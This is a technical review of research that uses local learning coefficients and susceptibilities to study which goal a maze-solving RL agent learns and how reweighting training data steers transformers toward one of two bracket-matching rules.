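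A bounded return can cause three problems, which the researchers tuned the sampler to avoid. If the noise is too strong, the sampled agents behave like generic bad policies, and their regret provides little information about the trained solution. If the chain stays too close to the trained weights, random error hides the excess regret. If the settings favor learning too much, the chain finds better policies and in effect continues the training.

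They also tested whether the LLC estimate was a linear function of regret. For each of the 23 networks with all three phases, they compared how much the estimate rose per unit of regret from phase 1 to phase 2 with how much it rose from phase 2 to phase 3. If the relationship were linear, the two rates would be equal on average, but they differed by more than chance would plausibly explain (p ≈ 0.0001). This rules out a linear relationship, but the estimate could still depend on regret in some nonlinear way.

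### Measuring only with the cheese in the corner

A better comparison would hold performance constant, and the researchers came close to this by estimating a data-refined LLC. They trained networks with α above zero but set α to 0 for the estimation, so the cheese was always in the corner. On these levels, phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret, because a shortest path to the corner is a shortest path to the cheese. The most return that either could lose is also the same.

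The local-minimum condition also holds when the cheese is always in the corner, because a phase 2 agent is then already optimal and no nearby weights can do better. It may not hold with α at 0.6, where small training steps eventually carry an agent out of phase 2. This suggests that some nearby weights have lower regret and that phase 2 is not a true minimum.

The comparison resembles the coin example. If the estimate on corner levels changes between phases 2 and 3, the change reflects a difference in the network that neither the regret nor the path lengths on those levels show.

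*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* reports that the transition is often visible in these estimates as a spike or an abrupt change in slope. This is the paper's most interesting result for measuring goals, because it suggests that an LLC could reveal a change that tests on the same levels would not. But the estimates varied much more than those with α at 0.6, both within a phase and between networks. They do not establish which of the two phases has the higher LLC on corner levels, or by how much. The researchers think better sampler settings might help, but left this for later work.

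Even a clear difference would have more than one possible explanation. A phase 3 agent might find the cheese on corner levels with the same general method it uses on other levels, and that method might need more precise weights than always going up and left. The estimate would then reflect the agent's skill at finding the cheese as well as its goal.

An agent that always takes a shortest path to the cheese is optimal for every α, so its exact LLC is the same for every α between 0 and 1, excluding the endpoints. Changing the proportions of input types did not matter earlier for the same reason. The researchers point out that networks trained with different values of α can therefore be compared by using a single value to estimate all their LLCs. But setting α to 0 removes a whole class of levels, which can lower the exact LLC.

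### A fall while behavior stays the same

After the agent had learned to find the cheese, the LLC estimate gradually fell from its peak in the later part of phase 3. This happened in every run, although the policy and the regret hardly changed. It is further evidence that the estimate does not depend on performance alone, since a fixed function of regret would have stayed level too.

The researchers say the estimate falls because gradient descent goes on to find simpler ways of representing the same policy. The weight norms were still rising at the time, so a general shrinking of the weights cannot be the cause. Alternatively, the agent may have kept becoming more decisive. If it already prefers the right action by a wide margin, a random change to its weights is less likely to make it choose another, so the sampled agents lose less return. The estimate would then fall even if the network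 still worked out its path in the same way.

Either way, the LLC can change substantially while the agent pursues the same target with the same success. An estimate taken early in phase 3 would make the pursuit of cheese look more complex than one taken late, so any comparison between goals has to account for how long each agent has trained. Elliott and colleagues later studied this agent again and found that several other measures of complexity fell during the same period. They also examined the network layer by layer to see what was changing.

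## Which parts of that agent carry its complexity?

Elliott and colleagues estimated weight-refined LLCs for six parts of the agent's network, as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* had proposed. While the mouse moves up or left at random, the last two layers have the highest estimated complexity. Once the agent starts to use the positions of the mouse and the cheese, the layers that process the picture of the grid have the highest. Elliott and colleagues also measured how each part responds to small changes in the starting positions, and tested their interpretation on several hundred trained agents. Their study is the published use of refined LLCs closest to the question of what an agent pursues.

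### The six components

| Component | Weights | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional block 1 | 9,728 | 5% |
| Convolutional block 2 | 41,632 | 21% |
| Convolutional block 3 | 46,240 | 23% |
| Feedforward layer 1 | 33,024 | 17% |
| Feedforward layer 2 | 65,792 | 33% |
| Policy head | 1,028 | 0.5% |

The convolutional blocks slide small filters over the picture and shrink it in three steps from 13 × 13 cells to 2 × 2. The feedforward layers turn the resulting 128 numbers into 256, and the policy head turns those into a score for each of the four moves. The researchers used the same sampler settings for each component as for the whole network.

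In phase 1, the second feedforward layer and the policy head have the highest estimates. This makes sense because the agent makes the same random choice whatever the picture shows. Changing the convolutional blocks hardly affects its moves, and weights that do not affect the regret have a coefficient of zero. In phase 2, the agent avoids the walls and collects cheese on its way to the corner, so it has to use the picture. The estimates for the convolutional blocks rise sharply and overtake the rest. All six estimates peak as the agent enters phase 3 and starts going to the cheese wherever it is, and those for the convolutional blocks are still well above the others.

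Size cannot explain this pattern, although comparing components of different sizes is risky. The policy head has only 0.5% of the weights but is still one of the two leading components in phase 1. The sizes also stay the same when the convolutional blocks overtake the others.

The timing matters for any conclusion about goals because the main shift in where the complexity lies comes before the apparent change of target. The convolutional blocks become the main carriers of complexity between phases 1 and 2, when the mouse still goes to the corner in most levels. That is also when the agent first uses the picture.

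### Shifting the starting positions

Elliott and colleagues then asked which situations each component's complexity depends on. For each of the 14,520 levels, they calculated every component's susceptibility to a small increase in how often that level occurs.

They read a positive susceptibility as a rise in effective complexity, though they acknowledge that the exact LLC does not respond to such small shifts. The susceptibility instead describes the regret landscape at the sampler's finite tolerance.

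The researchers grouped the levels by where the mouse starts relative to the cheese. In three of the eight groups, the mouse starts to the right of the cheese, below it, or both. We call these levels easy, because a mouse that moves only up and left can solve them, and we call the levels in the other five groups hard.

In phase 1, the easy levels have the largest susceptibilities, and the convolutional blocks account for only 1.2% of the variation. From phase 2 onwards, a single pattern dominated by those blocks accounts for around 90% or more. As the agent enters phase 3, the levels separate into two clouds. The hard levels have large positive susceptibilities, while those of the easy levels are near or below zero. This difference isn't visible in the agent's behavior, since it takes a shortest path to the cheese in both kinds of level.

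Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network handles easy and hard levels by different routes. In the extreme case, one group of weights would handle the easy levels and another the hard ones. Both groups could produce perfect behavior, but the weights in one might not need to be as precise. A real network doesn't divide so cleanly, though some weights could matter much more for one kind of level. They hypothesize that the agent keeps a simple route from phase 2 for easy levels and adds a more complex one for the rest.

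This does not follow from the sign of the susceptibilities. In language models, Baker and colleagues took a low susceptibility to mean that a component helps predict a token. By analogy, the components would matter more for the easy levels, not less.

The clouds could also reflect how common the levels are. With α at 0.6, easy levels make up 57.5% of the training levels, compared with 29% if the cheese were equally likely to be anywhere. The sampler penalizes regret in proportion to how often a level occurs, so sampled agents should do better on easy levels even if the network treats all levels alike. When the researchers estimated the susceptibilities on evenly distributed levels, the clouds did not consistently appear. Agents trained on evenly distributed levels therefore provide a better test.

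### Agents trained with the cheese anywhere

With α at 1, no direction is special and the agents skip the corner-seeking phase, but their susceptibilities are still often asymmetrical. In 79.2% of 101 agents, one or two directions had unusually low values early in phase 3. The researchers call these distinguished directions. In some agents, the low values were for levels with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese, and in others for levels with the mouse above, below or to the left.

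The initial weights largely determine an agent's distinguished direction. The researchers took two agents with different distinguished directions and retrained each from its own original initial weights, with different random levels and moves. Each retrained agent had the same distinguished direction as its original.

Training data can also influence which direction stands out. When an extra 20% of the training levels had the mouse directly to the right of the cheese, that direction alone stood out in 60 of 100 agents. With an extra 30%, it did so in 77 of 100, compared with about 15% of agents trained on evenly distributed levels. The researchers estimated these susceptibilities on evenly distributed levels, so the sampler did not favor any direction. This result is therefore the clearest evidence that the difference lies in the trained network.

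### Removing the streaks

In phase 1, almost all the hard levels have susceptibilities near zero, but two sets of them form thin lines, or "streaks". In one set, the mouse starts in the top row and the cheese is just below the top-left corner. In the other, the mouse starts in the left column and the cheese is just to the right of the corner. Across all six components, the streak levels have susceptibilities about four times as large as those of the other hard levels.

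Elliott and colleagues predicted that these levels help the agent learn to solve hard levels in general. To test this, they removed the streak levels from training. As a control, they removed the corresponding levels around the bottom-right corner from other agents' training.

| Training levels | Agents | In phase 3 by step 5,000 | In phase 3 by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
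| Without the control levels | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |
| Without the streaks | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |

The effect is remarkable given that the streaks contain only about 20 of the 14,520 levels, which make up less than 0.1% of the levels the agent sees in training.

The streaks probably matter because they are the hard levels in which the agent is most likely to discover the value of moving down or right. A phase 1 mouse that starts in the top row ends up in the corner, directly above the cheese, and keeps pushing against the walls until the episode ends, so even a small chance of moving down would earn it the reward. The control levels offer no such opportunity, because a phase 1 mouse moves away from the bottom-right corner. The experiment therefore shows that susceptibilities can identify influential training levels, but it is not evidence that the agent later uses two routes.

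### Steering the agent's activations

To look for the two routes more directly, the researchers adapted a method from Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They expected a specialized route to be harder to disrupt, so distinguished directions should resist interference better. For each layer, the test has three steps:

1. Record the layer's activations on a level where the mouse and the cheese share a row or column.
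2. Move the cheese to the same distance on the other side of the mouse, and record the activations again.
3. Add a multiple s of the difference to the original activations, and find the smallest s at which the agent stops preferring the move towards the cheese.

At s = 1, the layer's output is the same as it would be with the cheese on the other side. The threshold therefore measures how far the activations must move from their values for one cheese position towards their values for the other before the agent changes its choice. The researchers subtracted the average threshold for the other directions from the average for the distinguished ones, using 79 agents trained with α = 1.

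| Layer steered | Average difference in threshold | Agents with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional block 1 | −0.025 | 37% |
| Convolutional block 2 | +0.009 | 54% |
| Convolutional block 3 | +0.073 | 68% |
| Feedforward layer 1 | +0.080 | 72% |
| Feedforward layer 2 | +0.076 | 76% |

From the third block onwards, distinguished directions were harder to steer, and chance is a very unlikely explanation (p below 0.0000001 for each layer). Relative to its variation, the effect was larger in agents whose distinguished direction came from extra training levels. But about a quarter of the agents showed the opposite pattern even in the last layer tested, and in the first block distinguished directions were slightly easier to steer. Susceptibilities therefore predict something about the agent's internal computation on average, but not reliably for a single agent.

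Results for agents trained with α = 0.5 also supported the prediction. Distinguished directions had thresholds 0.12 higher at the start of phase 3 and, among the agents that still had such directions, 0.25 higher at the end of training.

### Regret by direction

Elliott and colleagues also tested the agents that the sampler produces by randomly changing all of the weights. They calculated these agents' average regret on levels from each direction. Early in phase 3, directions with low susceptibilities also had low regret, with a rank correlation of 0.77 for agents trained with α = 1 and 0.87 for those trained with α = 0.6. So random changes to the weights harm the agent's behavior less in some directions than in others.

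They present this as further evidence for the asymmetry, but the agreement is partly built into the calculation. For a component C and a level s, the part of the estimated susceptibility that depends on s is

⟨φ_C⟩_C · ⟨G_s⟩_all − ⟨φ_C · G_s⟩_C.

Here φ_C is the excess regret when only C varies, and G_s is the regret on level s. The brackets denote averages over sampled agents, and their subscripts indicate which weights vary.

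Suppose random changes to one layer raise the regret by about 0.02 on every level, while changes to the whole network raise it by about 0.3. The first term is then 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, and the second is about 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. For such a layer, the susceptibility is nearly a constant multiple of the average regret on s when all the weights vary, which is the quantity the researchers compared it with.

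Each direction had separate sampling runs, which prevents shared random errors but doesn't make the quantities independent. Steering is stronger evidence because its thresholds are not used to calculate the susceptibility.

### Four measures that fell together

In phase 3, the whole network's LLC estimate falls even though the behavior hardly changes. To find out what was becoming simpler, the researchers tracked three other measures in ten agents trained with α at 0.6. A rank correlation of −1 in the table would mean the measure fell at every step.

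| Measure | What it describes | Average rank correlation with training step |
|---|---|---|
| LLC estimate | complexity of the whole network | −0.99 |
| Variation in regret between directions | how unevenly random damage affects the agent | −0.79 |
| Distance between the two clouds, relative to their spread | how differently the network treats easy and hard levels | −0.52 |
| Hessian trace | total curvature of the regret landscape | −0.49 |

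Elliott and colleagues interpret the joint decline as a simplification in which the network gradually stops treating the two kinds of level differently. The measures also fell in agents trained with α = 1, which never learned to seek the corner. The researchers attribute the initial asymmetry in those agents to their random starting weights.

The evidence that the LLC estimate and the Hessian trace decline together is uneven. In a larger group of 30 agents with α at 0.6, the LLC estimate fell in 29 but the trace fell in only 19. With α at 0.5, the LLC estimate fell in all 30 and the trace in 16. Both fell in every agent only when α was 1. Agents with a larger fall in the LLC estimate did not tend to have a larger fall in the trace in any of the three settings.

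The distance between the clouds followed the LLC much more closely when the researchers did not divide it by the clouds' spread, with a rank correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.54. This is expected from the formula above, because a component's average excess regret is its LLC estimate divided by nβ, so all of its susceptibilities tend to shrink when that estimate falls. The correlation of 0.54 is therefore the better guide to whether the two kinds of level are becoming more alike.

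### Where the measurements disagree

Three findings conflict with the idea that susceptibilities reveal a simple route left over from phase 2.

Agents trained with α at 0.5 were harder to steer on levels with the mouse to the right of the cheese or below it, whether or not the susceptibilities of those levels stood out. At the end of training, the difference in threshold between these levels and the others was 0.25 in the 41 agents where the susceptibilities stood out and 0.17 in the 63 where they did not. Whether the mouse lay in an easy or a hard direction from the cheese explained 25% of the variation in thresholds at the start of phase 3. Adding susceptibilities estimated on evenly distributed levels raised this only to 28%, and adding those estimated on the training levels made almost no difference. In a smaller group with α at 0.6, susceptibilities predicted the thresholds at the start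 of phase 3 better than direction did.

Agents that went straight from phase 1 to phase 3 showed a larger difference in steering threshold between the easy directions and the others, though the difference should have been smaller if the simple route came from phase 2. At the start of phase 3, it was 0.193 in the 25 agents that skipped phase 2 and 0.111 in the 79 that did not. By the end of training, the figures were 0.297 and 0.176.

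The susceptibilities gave only weak support for the hypothesis. At the end of training, the easy levels stood out more in agents that had been through phase 2, but those agents had entered phase 3 later, so the pattern had less time to fade. When the researchers compared all agents 6,000 steps after they entered phase 3, the difference was no longer significant, and only a weak correlation with the time spent in phase 2 remained.

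The steering asymmetry did not fall when the measured complexity did. In agents trained with α at 1, the directions distinguished early in phase 3 had thresholds 0.076 higher at that point and 0.127 higher at the end of training. Over phase 3, the LLC estimate typically fell by almost three quarters. By the end, only 2 of 97 agents had distinguished directions that could be identified from the susceptibilities, compared with 80 of 101 earlier.

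Elliott and colleagues leave these conflicts open. The simple route might be real but disappear quickly, or the clouds might be a temporary effect of entering a new phase. They also suggest that the asymmetry has several aspects, and that steering detects one that does not fade. They cannot tell from their data whether the two routes become equally complex, the network reorganizes without becoming simpler, or all the measures just shrink together.

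The last possibility fits the suggestion that the LLC estimate falls because the agent becomes more decisive. If so, the agent could still change its choice at the same point between two cheese positions, and a lower LLC would not mean that the two routes had merged.

### Limits and cost

These experiments all use one small grid with fixed rules, where the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. The researchers did not systematically check whether the clouds persist under other sampler settings, and they note that perturbing the task in other ways could reveal other structure. The experiments also have the usual limitation that the theory describes a Bayesian learner rather than gradient descent. The researchers' May 2026 paper uses the condition on optimal policies that *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* corrected in November, but the corrected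 condition also holds in this grid.

The method takes a lot of compute even for such a small network. Each set of susceptibilities requires five sampling chains for each component and five for the whole network. At about half a GPU-hour per chain, the total is 17.5 GPU-hours, while training the agent takes about four.

Elliott and colleagues also tried to use the susceptibilities to choose training levels that would change how phase 3 develops. The results were not clear enough for them to pursue.

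### The proposed extension to human feedback

Elliott and colleagues propose applying the method to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training that makes answers more likely when a reward model scores them highly. The prompt corresponds to the agent's starting position, and the score corresponds to its reward. Researchers could therefore measure how a component responds when certain prompts become more common or when the reward model scores certain answers differently.

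They expect the preference for simple solutions to matter here because reward models learn from relatively little data. For example, a reward model might learn that long answers are good instead of what makes an answer useful. Susceptibilities might show which features of the data a reward model treats alike.

For the assistant itself, the main obstacle is the amount of computation required. In ordinary language modeling, researchers only have to calculate the loss on existing text for each sampled setting of the weights. To estimate regret, they have to generate new answers from the model and score them. Elliott and colleagues think the method will need a substitute for regret that takes less computation, such as a learned estimate of future reward. They also leave open which quantities researchers should measure.

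*Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), which shares one author with their paper, addressed the part about reward models. It used susceptibilities to reweight the training data of a reward model that favored long and heavily formatted answers. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on test pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where the better answer had it. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

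The susceptibilities in that experiment described the model's losses on a benchmark, not the refined LLCs of its components, and the researchers did not train an assistant with the reward model. So although the experiment shows that the general approach can work at a useful scale, the proposal to study an assistant's components during reinforcement learning remains untested.

### No separate store for the goal

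Elliott and colleagues located complexity in the gridworld agent's processing of the picture and, less certainly, in its uneven treatment of directions. No component became complex only when the agent switched from heading for the corner to going to the cheese. All six estimates rose at that point, as one would expect if the agent was learning to move in new directions as well as changing its target.

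This doesn't rule out the possibility that a small part of the network selects the target. Every component has at least a thousand weights, and a single weight that acts quadratically on the regret adds only 1/2 to the exact LLC. The estimates vary by tens between agents, so the contribution of a handful of decisive weights would not be noticeable.

Mini and colleagues had looked for a representation of the goal in the activations of a larger maze-solving network, with 3.5 million weights. Its training mazes always had the cheese near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activations) tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing their values with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's preferred move at a crucial junction in 40% of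 cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

Changing a single activation by hand often sent the agent to a chosen location. Moving the cheese itself worked better, which suggests that other parts of the network also encode its location. Mini and colleagues therefore describe the network's goal representations as redundant and distributed.

Even these channels mainly record where the cheese is, which any cheese-seeking agent needs to know. The agent sometimes ignored the location the researchers wrote into them, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. So at least part of what determined whether it went to that location or to the corner must have been outside these channels.

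## Can training data be chosen to make one learned rule costlier than its rival?

Wang and Murfet tried to control which of two rules a network learns by adding training examples that raise the LLC of one rule more than the other. Both rules fit every training example, so the labels did not determine which one a network learned. Both times, the added examples changed which rule the networks learned, as intended. But one of the two predictions about the LLC was wrong, and the added examples may also have affected training in ways unrelated to the LLC.

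### Two rules for brackets

The task comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, in which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to label sequences of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Both rules use a running total that, from left to right, goes up by 1 for each opening bracket and down by 1 for each closing one. Under the equal-count rule, a sequence is true if the total ends at zero. Under the nesting rule, the total must also never fall below zero.

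| Sequence | Running total | Equal count | Nesting | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true | training |
| `(())()))` | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0, −1, −2 | false | false | training ("almost nested") |
| `))(()())` | −1, −2, −1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2 | false | false | training ("almost equal") |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | true | false | held out |

Half of the training sequences satisfy both the nesting rule and the equal-count rule, and half satisfy neither. The researchers kept sequences that satisfy only the equal-count rule out of training and used 1,000 of them as a test. A network that follows the nesting rule rejects them all and scores 1, while one that follows the equal-count rule accepts them all and scores 0.

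All 270 networks labeled at least 99% of ordinary validation sequences correctly, but their scores on the held-out sequences mostly fell into two clusters, one for each rule. Networks in a third, small cluster classified held-out sequences by their first symbol, rejecting those that began with a closing bracket. They could not have used this shortcut on ordinary data, because it mislabels half of the false sequences. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut remains from early in training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

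The rule a network learned depended on its architecture as well as the training data. One-layer networks never learned nesting, while two- and three-layer networks could learn either rule, depending partly on their random starting weights. Weight decay made nesting more common in two-layer networks and less common in three-layer ones, so neither rule is simpler for every architecture.

Like "move right" and "go to the coin", the two rules perform equally well in training but can be told apart on unfamiliar inputs. But a bracket classifier does not pursue an outcome. Its two rules are also different computations, since nesting requires a check at every position that equal counting does not, whereas two goals could rely on exactly the same skills. The experiment therefore tests whether researchers can influence which of two solutions a network learns, which would be useful for goals, but it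 doesn't isolate anything like a goal.

### Deriving the intervention

The idea is to measure how each training example affects the LLC at each of the two solutions. Let χ_N(x) be the susceptibility of a nesting network to giving example x slightly more weight, and χ_E(x) the susceptibility of an equal-count network. These describe the whole network, not one component. If we change the weight of each example by a small amount h(x), the expected changes in complexity are proportional to

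Σ χ_N(x) h(x) for nesting, and Σ χ_E(x) h(x) for equal count.

To favor nesting, we want the first sum to be −ε and the second to be +ε, for some small ε. Many choices of h achieve this. Wang and Murfet take the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is

h(x) = ε [(a + b) χ_E(x) − (b + c) χ_N(x)] / (ac − b²),

where a = Σ χ_N(x)², c = Σ χ_E(x)² and b = Σ χ_N(x) χ_E(x). If a and c are equal, this simplifies to

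h(x) = ε [χ_E(x) − χ_N(x)] / (a − b).

Each example's weight should therefore change in proportion to its susceptibility gap, χ_E(x) − χ_N(x). (Wang and Murfet also assume that b is zero, but the direction of the change does not depend on b when a and c are equal.)

Suppose there are three examples:

| Example | χ_N | χ_E | Gap | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | −2 | −ε/2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | +ε/2 |
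| C | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The changes lower the first sum by ε, since 3 × (−ε/2) + 1 × (ε/2) = −ε, and raise the second by the same amount. Example C has the largest susceptibilities but keeps its weight, because it affects both rules equally. Reversing the signs would favor equal counting instead.

### From the formula to two datasets

Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training sequences in 30 of the original networks. They chose networks with two or three layers, four attention heads per layer and the same weight decay because this group included both rules and trained stably. They estimated the gap by comparing the three networks with the highest held-out scores (all about 0.91) to the three with the lowest (0.111, 0.001 and 0.000).

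The researchers then looked for patterns among the sequences with the most extreme gaps. Those that affected nesting networks most, relative to equal-count networks, tended to be correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and the researchers called them "almost nested". At the other extreme, some of the strongest examples were true sequences with no obvious pattern. The researchers instead used false sequences that were nearly as extreme and easier to describe, which they called "almost equal". In these, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differed by two, and the running totals tended to spend more time below zero than above it.

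So the researchers wrote a recipe for each pattern, generated new sequences from it, and used them to replace randomly chosen false sequences in the training set of 200,000. They did not apply the formula's weights directly.

| Dataset | New sequences | Copies of each | False sequences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nested | 18,300 | 2 | 36,600 |
| Almost equal | 19,000 | 4 | 67,100 |

About 500 of every 100,000 randomly generated sequences fit the "almost nested" recipe, but these make up more than a third of the false examples in the first dataset. "Almost equal" sequences are more common among random sequences, at about 3,700 in 100,000, and make up about 70% of the false examples in the second dataset. According to the published figures, the second dataset also has 8,900 more false examples than true ones, while the original and "almost nested" datasets are evenly split.

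### What happened to the LLCs and the rules

The researchers expected the "almost nested" data to raise the LLC of nesting and the "almost equal" data to raise the LLC of equal counting. To check this, they took 15 three-layer networks trained on the original data and estimated the data-refined LLC of each whole network on all three datasets. They also trained 100 new networks on each dataset, using ten sets of starting weights and ten orderings of the data.

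| Dataset | LLC of nesting networks | LLC of equal-count networks | Mean held-out score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | rises substantially | hardly changes | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | falls most | falls less | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" data, all 100 networks learned equal counting, although the original data had produced a mixture of the two rules and the new sequences were false under both. The LLCs also changed as predicted. The "almost equal" data had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference in strength to rarity, since adding rare kinds of examples should matter more than adding common ones.

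A mean of 0.497 doesn't imply that half the networks learned nesting. Even the best nesting networks in the original group scored only about 0.91, and a network can get an intermediate score by following neither rule consistently.

### The prediction that failed

The "almost equal" data were meant to make equal counting more complex. Instead, the estimated LLC fell for both rules, and it fell more for nesting. The difference between the two still moved in nesting's favor, so the retraining result was in the intended direction, though for a different reason than planned. Wang and Murfet suggest that the intervention may have been too large, since susceptibilities describe only very small shifts in the data.

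That is plausible when the intervention replaces two thirds of the false examples. *Patterning in Practice*, the reward-model study, also used shifts far too large for a linear approximation to be reliable. It concludes that susceptibilities give only the direction of such an intervention, and that the direction being useful for large shifts is an empirical finding, not a consequence of the theory.

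But the LLC of equal counting could have fallen even after a tiny shift, for three reasons.

The researchers selected sequences by the gap between two susceptibilities, χ_E for equal-count networks minus χ_N for nesting networks. The gap can be large and positive because χ_E is high or because χ_N is very low. If χ_E is −1 and χ_N is −5, the gap is 4, but adding the sequence should lower both LLCs and lower nesting's more, which is the pattern the researchers found. *Patterning* describes the "almost equal" sequences as having high susceptibility for equal-count networks, but selecting by the gap does not guarantee this.

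The new sequences also replaced other false sequences, so their effect depends on what was removed. Suppose the average false sequence has a χ_E of 2 and an "almost equal" one has a χ_E of 1. Adding the "almost equal" sequence raises the LLC of equal counting, but removing the average one lowers it by more.

Finally, the susceptibility tracks excess loss on the original data, while the new LLC estimates use the loss on the new data. Differentiating the LLC estimate gives

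rate of change = (nβ)² χ + nβ ⟨ΔL(w) − ΔL(w*)⟩,

where ΔL is the loss on the added data minus the loss on the original data, and the brackets denote an average over sampled weights. The second term is missing from the susceptibility. As Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, explain, the choice of the quantity being tracked determines what a susceptibility measures.

The missing term can reverse the sign. In the earlier example, a single weight w has a loss of w² on the original data and 3w² on the added data. With Wang and Murfet's sampler settings for this task (nβ = 100 and a localization strength of 500), the first term is −0.08 and the second, missing term is +0.29. The susceptibility is therefore negative even though the estimated LLC rises.

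The estimates may also be too low, because the 15 networks were trained on the original data and may not be at a minimum of the new loss. Baker and colleagues associate this risk with large shifts.

Researchers could test these explanations without training many more networks. They could first report the average χ_N and χ_E of the added and removed sequences. They could then introduce the "almost equal" data gradually, replacing 1%, 5%, 20% and finally all of the chosen false sequences, and estimate the LLCs at each step. They could also recompute the susceptibilities at each step, as Hitchcock and colleagues did for data distributions away from the one their model was trained on. If the size of the shift is the cause, the LLC of equal counting should rise at first and fall later. If it falls from the beginning, the cause must be something else.

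### Other ways the examples could have worked

Adding the sequences changed which rule the retrained networks learned, but this does not show that the change in LLC was the cause, because the sequences also changed the loss and made some shortcuts more useful than others.

The loss matters even within the Bayesian theory. Wang and Murfet treat both rules as having zero training loss, in which case only the LLC can separate them. But a network that outputs probabilities cannot reach exactly zero loss. With 200,000 examples, one unit of LLC adds log n, or about 12.2, to the free energy. An extra loss of 0.0003 on each of the 36,600 added "almost nested" examples would add about the same amount, and a network would incur that loss by giving the right answer a probability of 99.97% instead of 100%. Nesting networks might well give the right answer a slightly lower probability on sequences that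 break their rule only at the very end.

Researchers could check this by training existing nesting networks further on the "almost nested" data and comparing their loss with that of equal-count networks. If the networks keep the nesting rule and reach the same loss, the difference in loss is not the explanation. The LLC estimates would also be more reliable, because the networks would be closer to a minimum on the new data.

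Shortcuts are another possibility. The recipe for "almost equal" sequences requires that, at every step, the running total has spent at least as much time below zero as above it. Taken literally, this makes every added sequence begin with a closing bracket, so the first-symbol shortcut labels all of them correctly. The shortcut correctly labels half of the false examples in the original data and roughly 85% of those in the "almost equal" data. It fails on nearly all "almost nested" sequences because they begin with an opening bracket.

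This could affect the held-out score. Of all sequences of length 20 that have equal counts but are not nested, 55% begin with a closing bracket, so a network that used only the first symbol would score about 0.55 without having learned nesting. In Li and colleagues' experiments, only one-layer networks trained without weight decay ended up with this shortcut, so it may be unlikely in the larger networks that Wang and Murfet retrained. But the shortcut helps far more on the "almost equal" data than it did on the original data.

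A simple check is to score the retrained networks only on held-out sequences that begin with an opening bracket. Networks that follow the nesting rule would reject these, while networks that use the first symbol would accept them. Researchers could also examine the attention heads. Li and colleagues found that networks with heads that distinguish positions where the running total is below zero usually follow the nesting rule on held-out sequences. They identified these heads using ordinary data alone. Disabling some of them made the networks follow the nesting rule more closely, so the heads are better used as a sign of the rule than as an explanation of it.

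Even if the networks learned nesting, the added data may have helped by making a partial version of the rule useful early in training. A network that has learned only to reject sequences whose total falls below zero can reject every "almost equal" sequence without counting exactly. In an "almost nested" sequence, the total falls below zero only at the last two symbols, where the final count gives the same answer. The new data could influence which method a network develops first, and the network might then keep that method regardless of the final LLCs.

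Changing the order of the data would help to distinguish an effect of the training path from the Bayesian account. One group of networks could receive the added sequences only early in training and another only late, with the same examples overall. A Bayesian learner would reach the same conclusion in both cases. If the added sequences had a much larger effect when they came early, the path of training would matter more than the LLCs of the finished solutions.

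*Patterning in Practice* used two controls that the bracket experiment lacks. The first compared the susceptibility-based weights with weights based only on answer length, the most obvious feature of the bias. The length-based weights performed much worse, so the susceptibilities contributed more than a crude correction for length. The second control restored the normal weights of 2,112 training pairs suspected of causing a side effect, which removed about two thirds of that effect.

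For brackets, a comparable control would add sequences that share the surface features of the chosen ones but have no susceptibility gap. For example, some could end in two closing brackets and others begin with one. Another dataset could repeat randomly chosen false sequences in the same proportions, to test whether the repetition itself matters.

The strongest test would vary the LLC gap and the surface features separately. Researchers could build several datasets from different kinds of sequences that all produce the same LLC gap between the two rules, after checking that the losses are equal. If the gap determines which rule a network learns, each dataset should produce about the same proportion of nesting networks. If the proportions differ widely, the kind of sequence has its own effect.

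## Could such a measurement separate an objective from the abilities that serve it?

No published study has measured the complexity of an agent's objective apart from the complexity of its abilities. Refined LLCs suggest three ways to try:

1. Let only the weights thought to hold the goal vary.
2. Compare inputs on which two rival goals require different actions with inputs on which they require the same ones.
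3. Compare networks that have equal abilities but pursue different targets.

The toy networks and proposed experiments below are illustrations worked out from the definition of the LLC. Unlike the findings credited to named researchers, they do not come from the literature.

### Varying only the goal's weights

Suppose an agent can meet a piece of cheese in ten situations. It has one ability weight for each situation, c₁ to c₁₀, which encodes the move that brings it closer to the cheese. A single goal number g multiplies all ten weights, so the output in situation i is g × cᵢ. The agent approaches the cheese if g is 1 and moves away with equal skill if g is −1. Each situation has a nonzero target output in training, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors.

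With the abilities frozen, the loss is quadratic in g, so the goal has an LLC of 1/2. With g frozen, the loss is quadratic in each of the ten ability weights, so together they have an LLC of 5. When all eleven weights can vary, doubling g and halving every ability weight leaves the outputs unchanged, so there is one free direction. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the loss is quadratic in every other direction, the LLC is half the difference between the number of weights and the number of free directions. The eleven weights together therefore have an LLC of (11 − 1)/2 = 5.

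| Weights that may vary | g is learned | g is built in as a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Abilities only | 5 | 5 |
| All | 5 | 5 |

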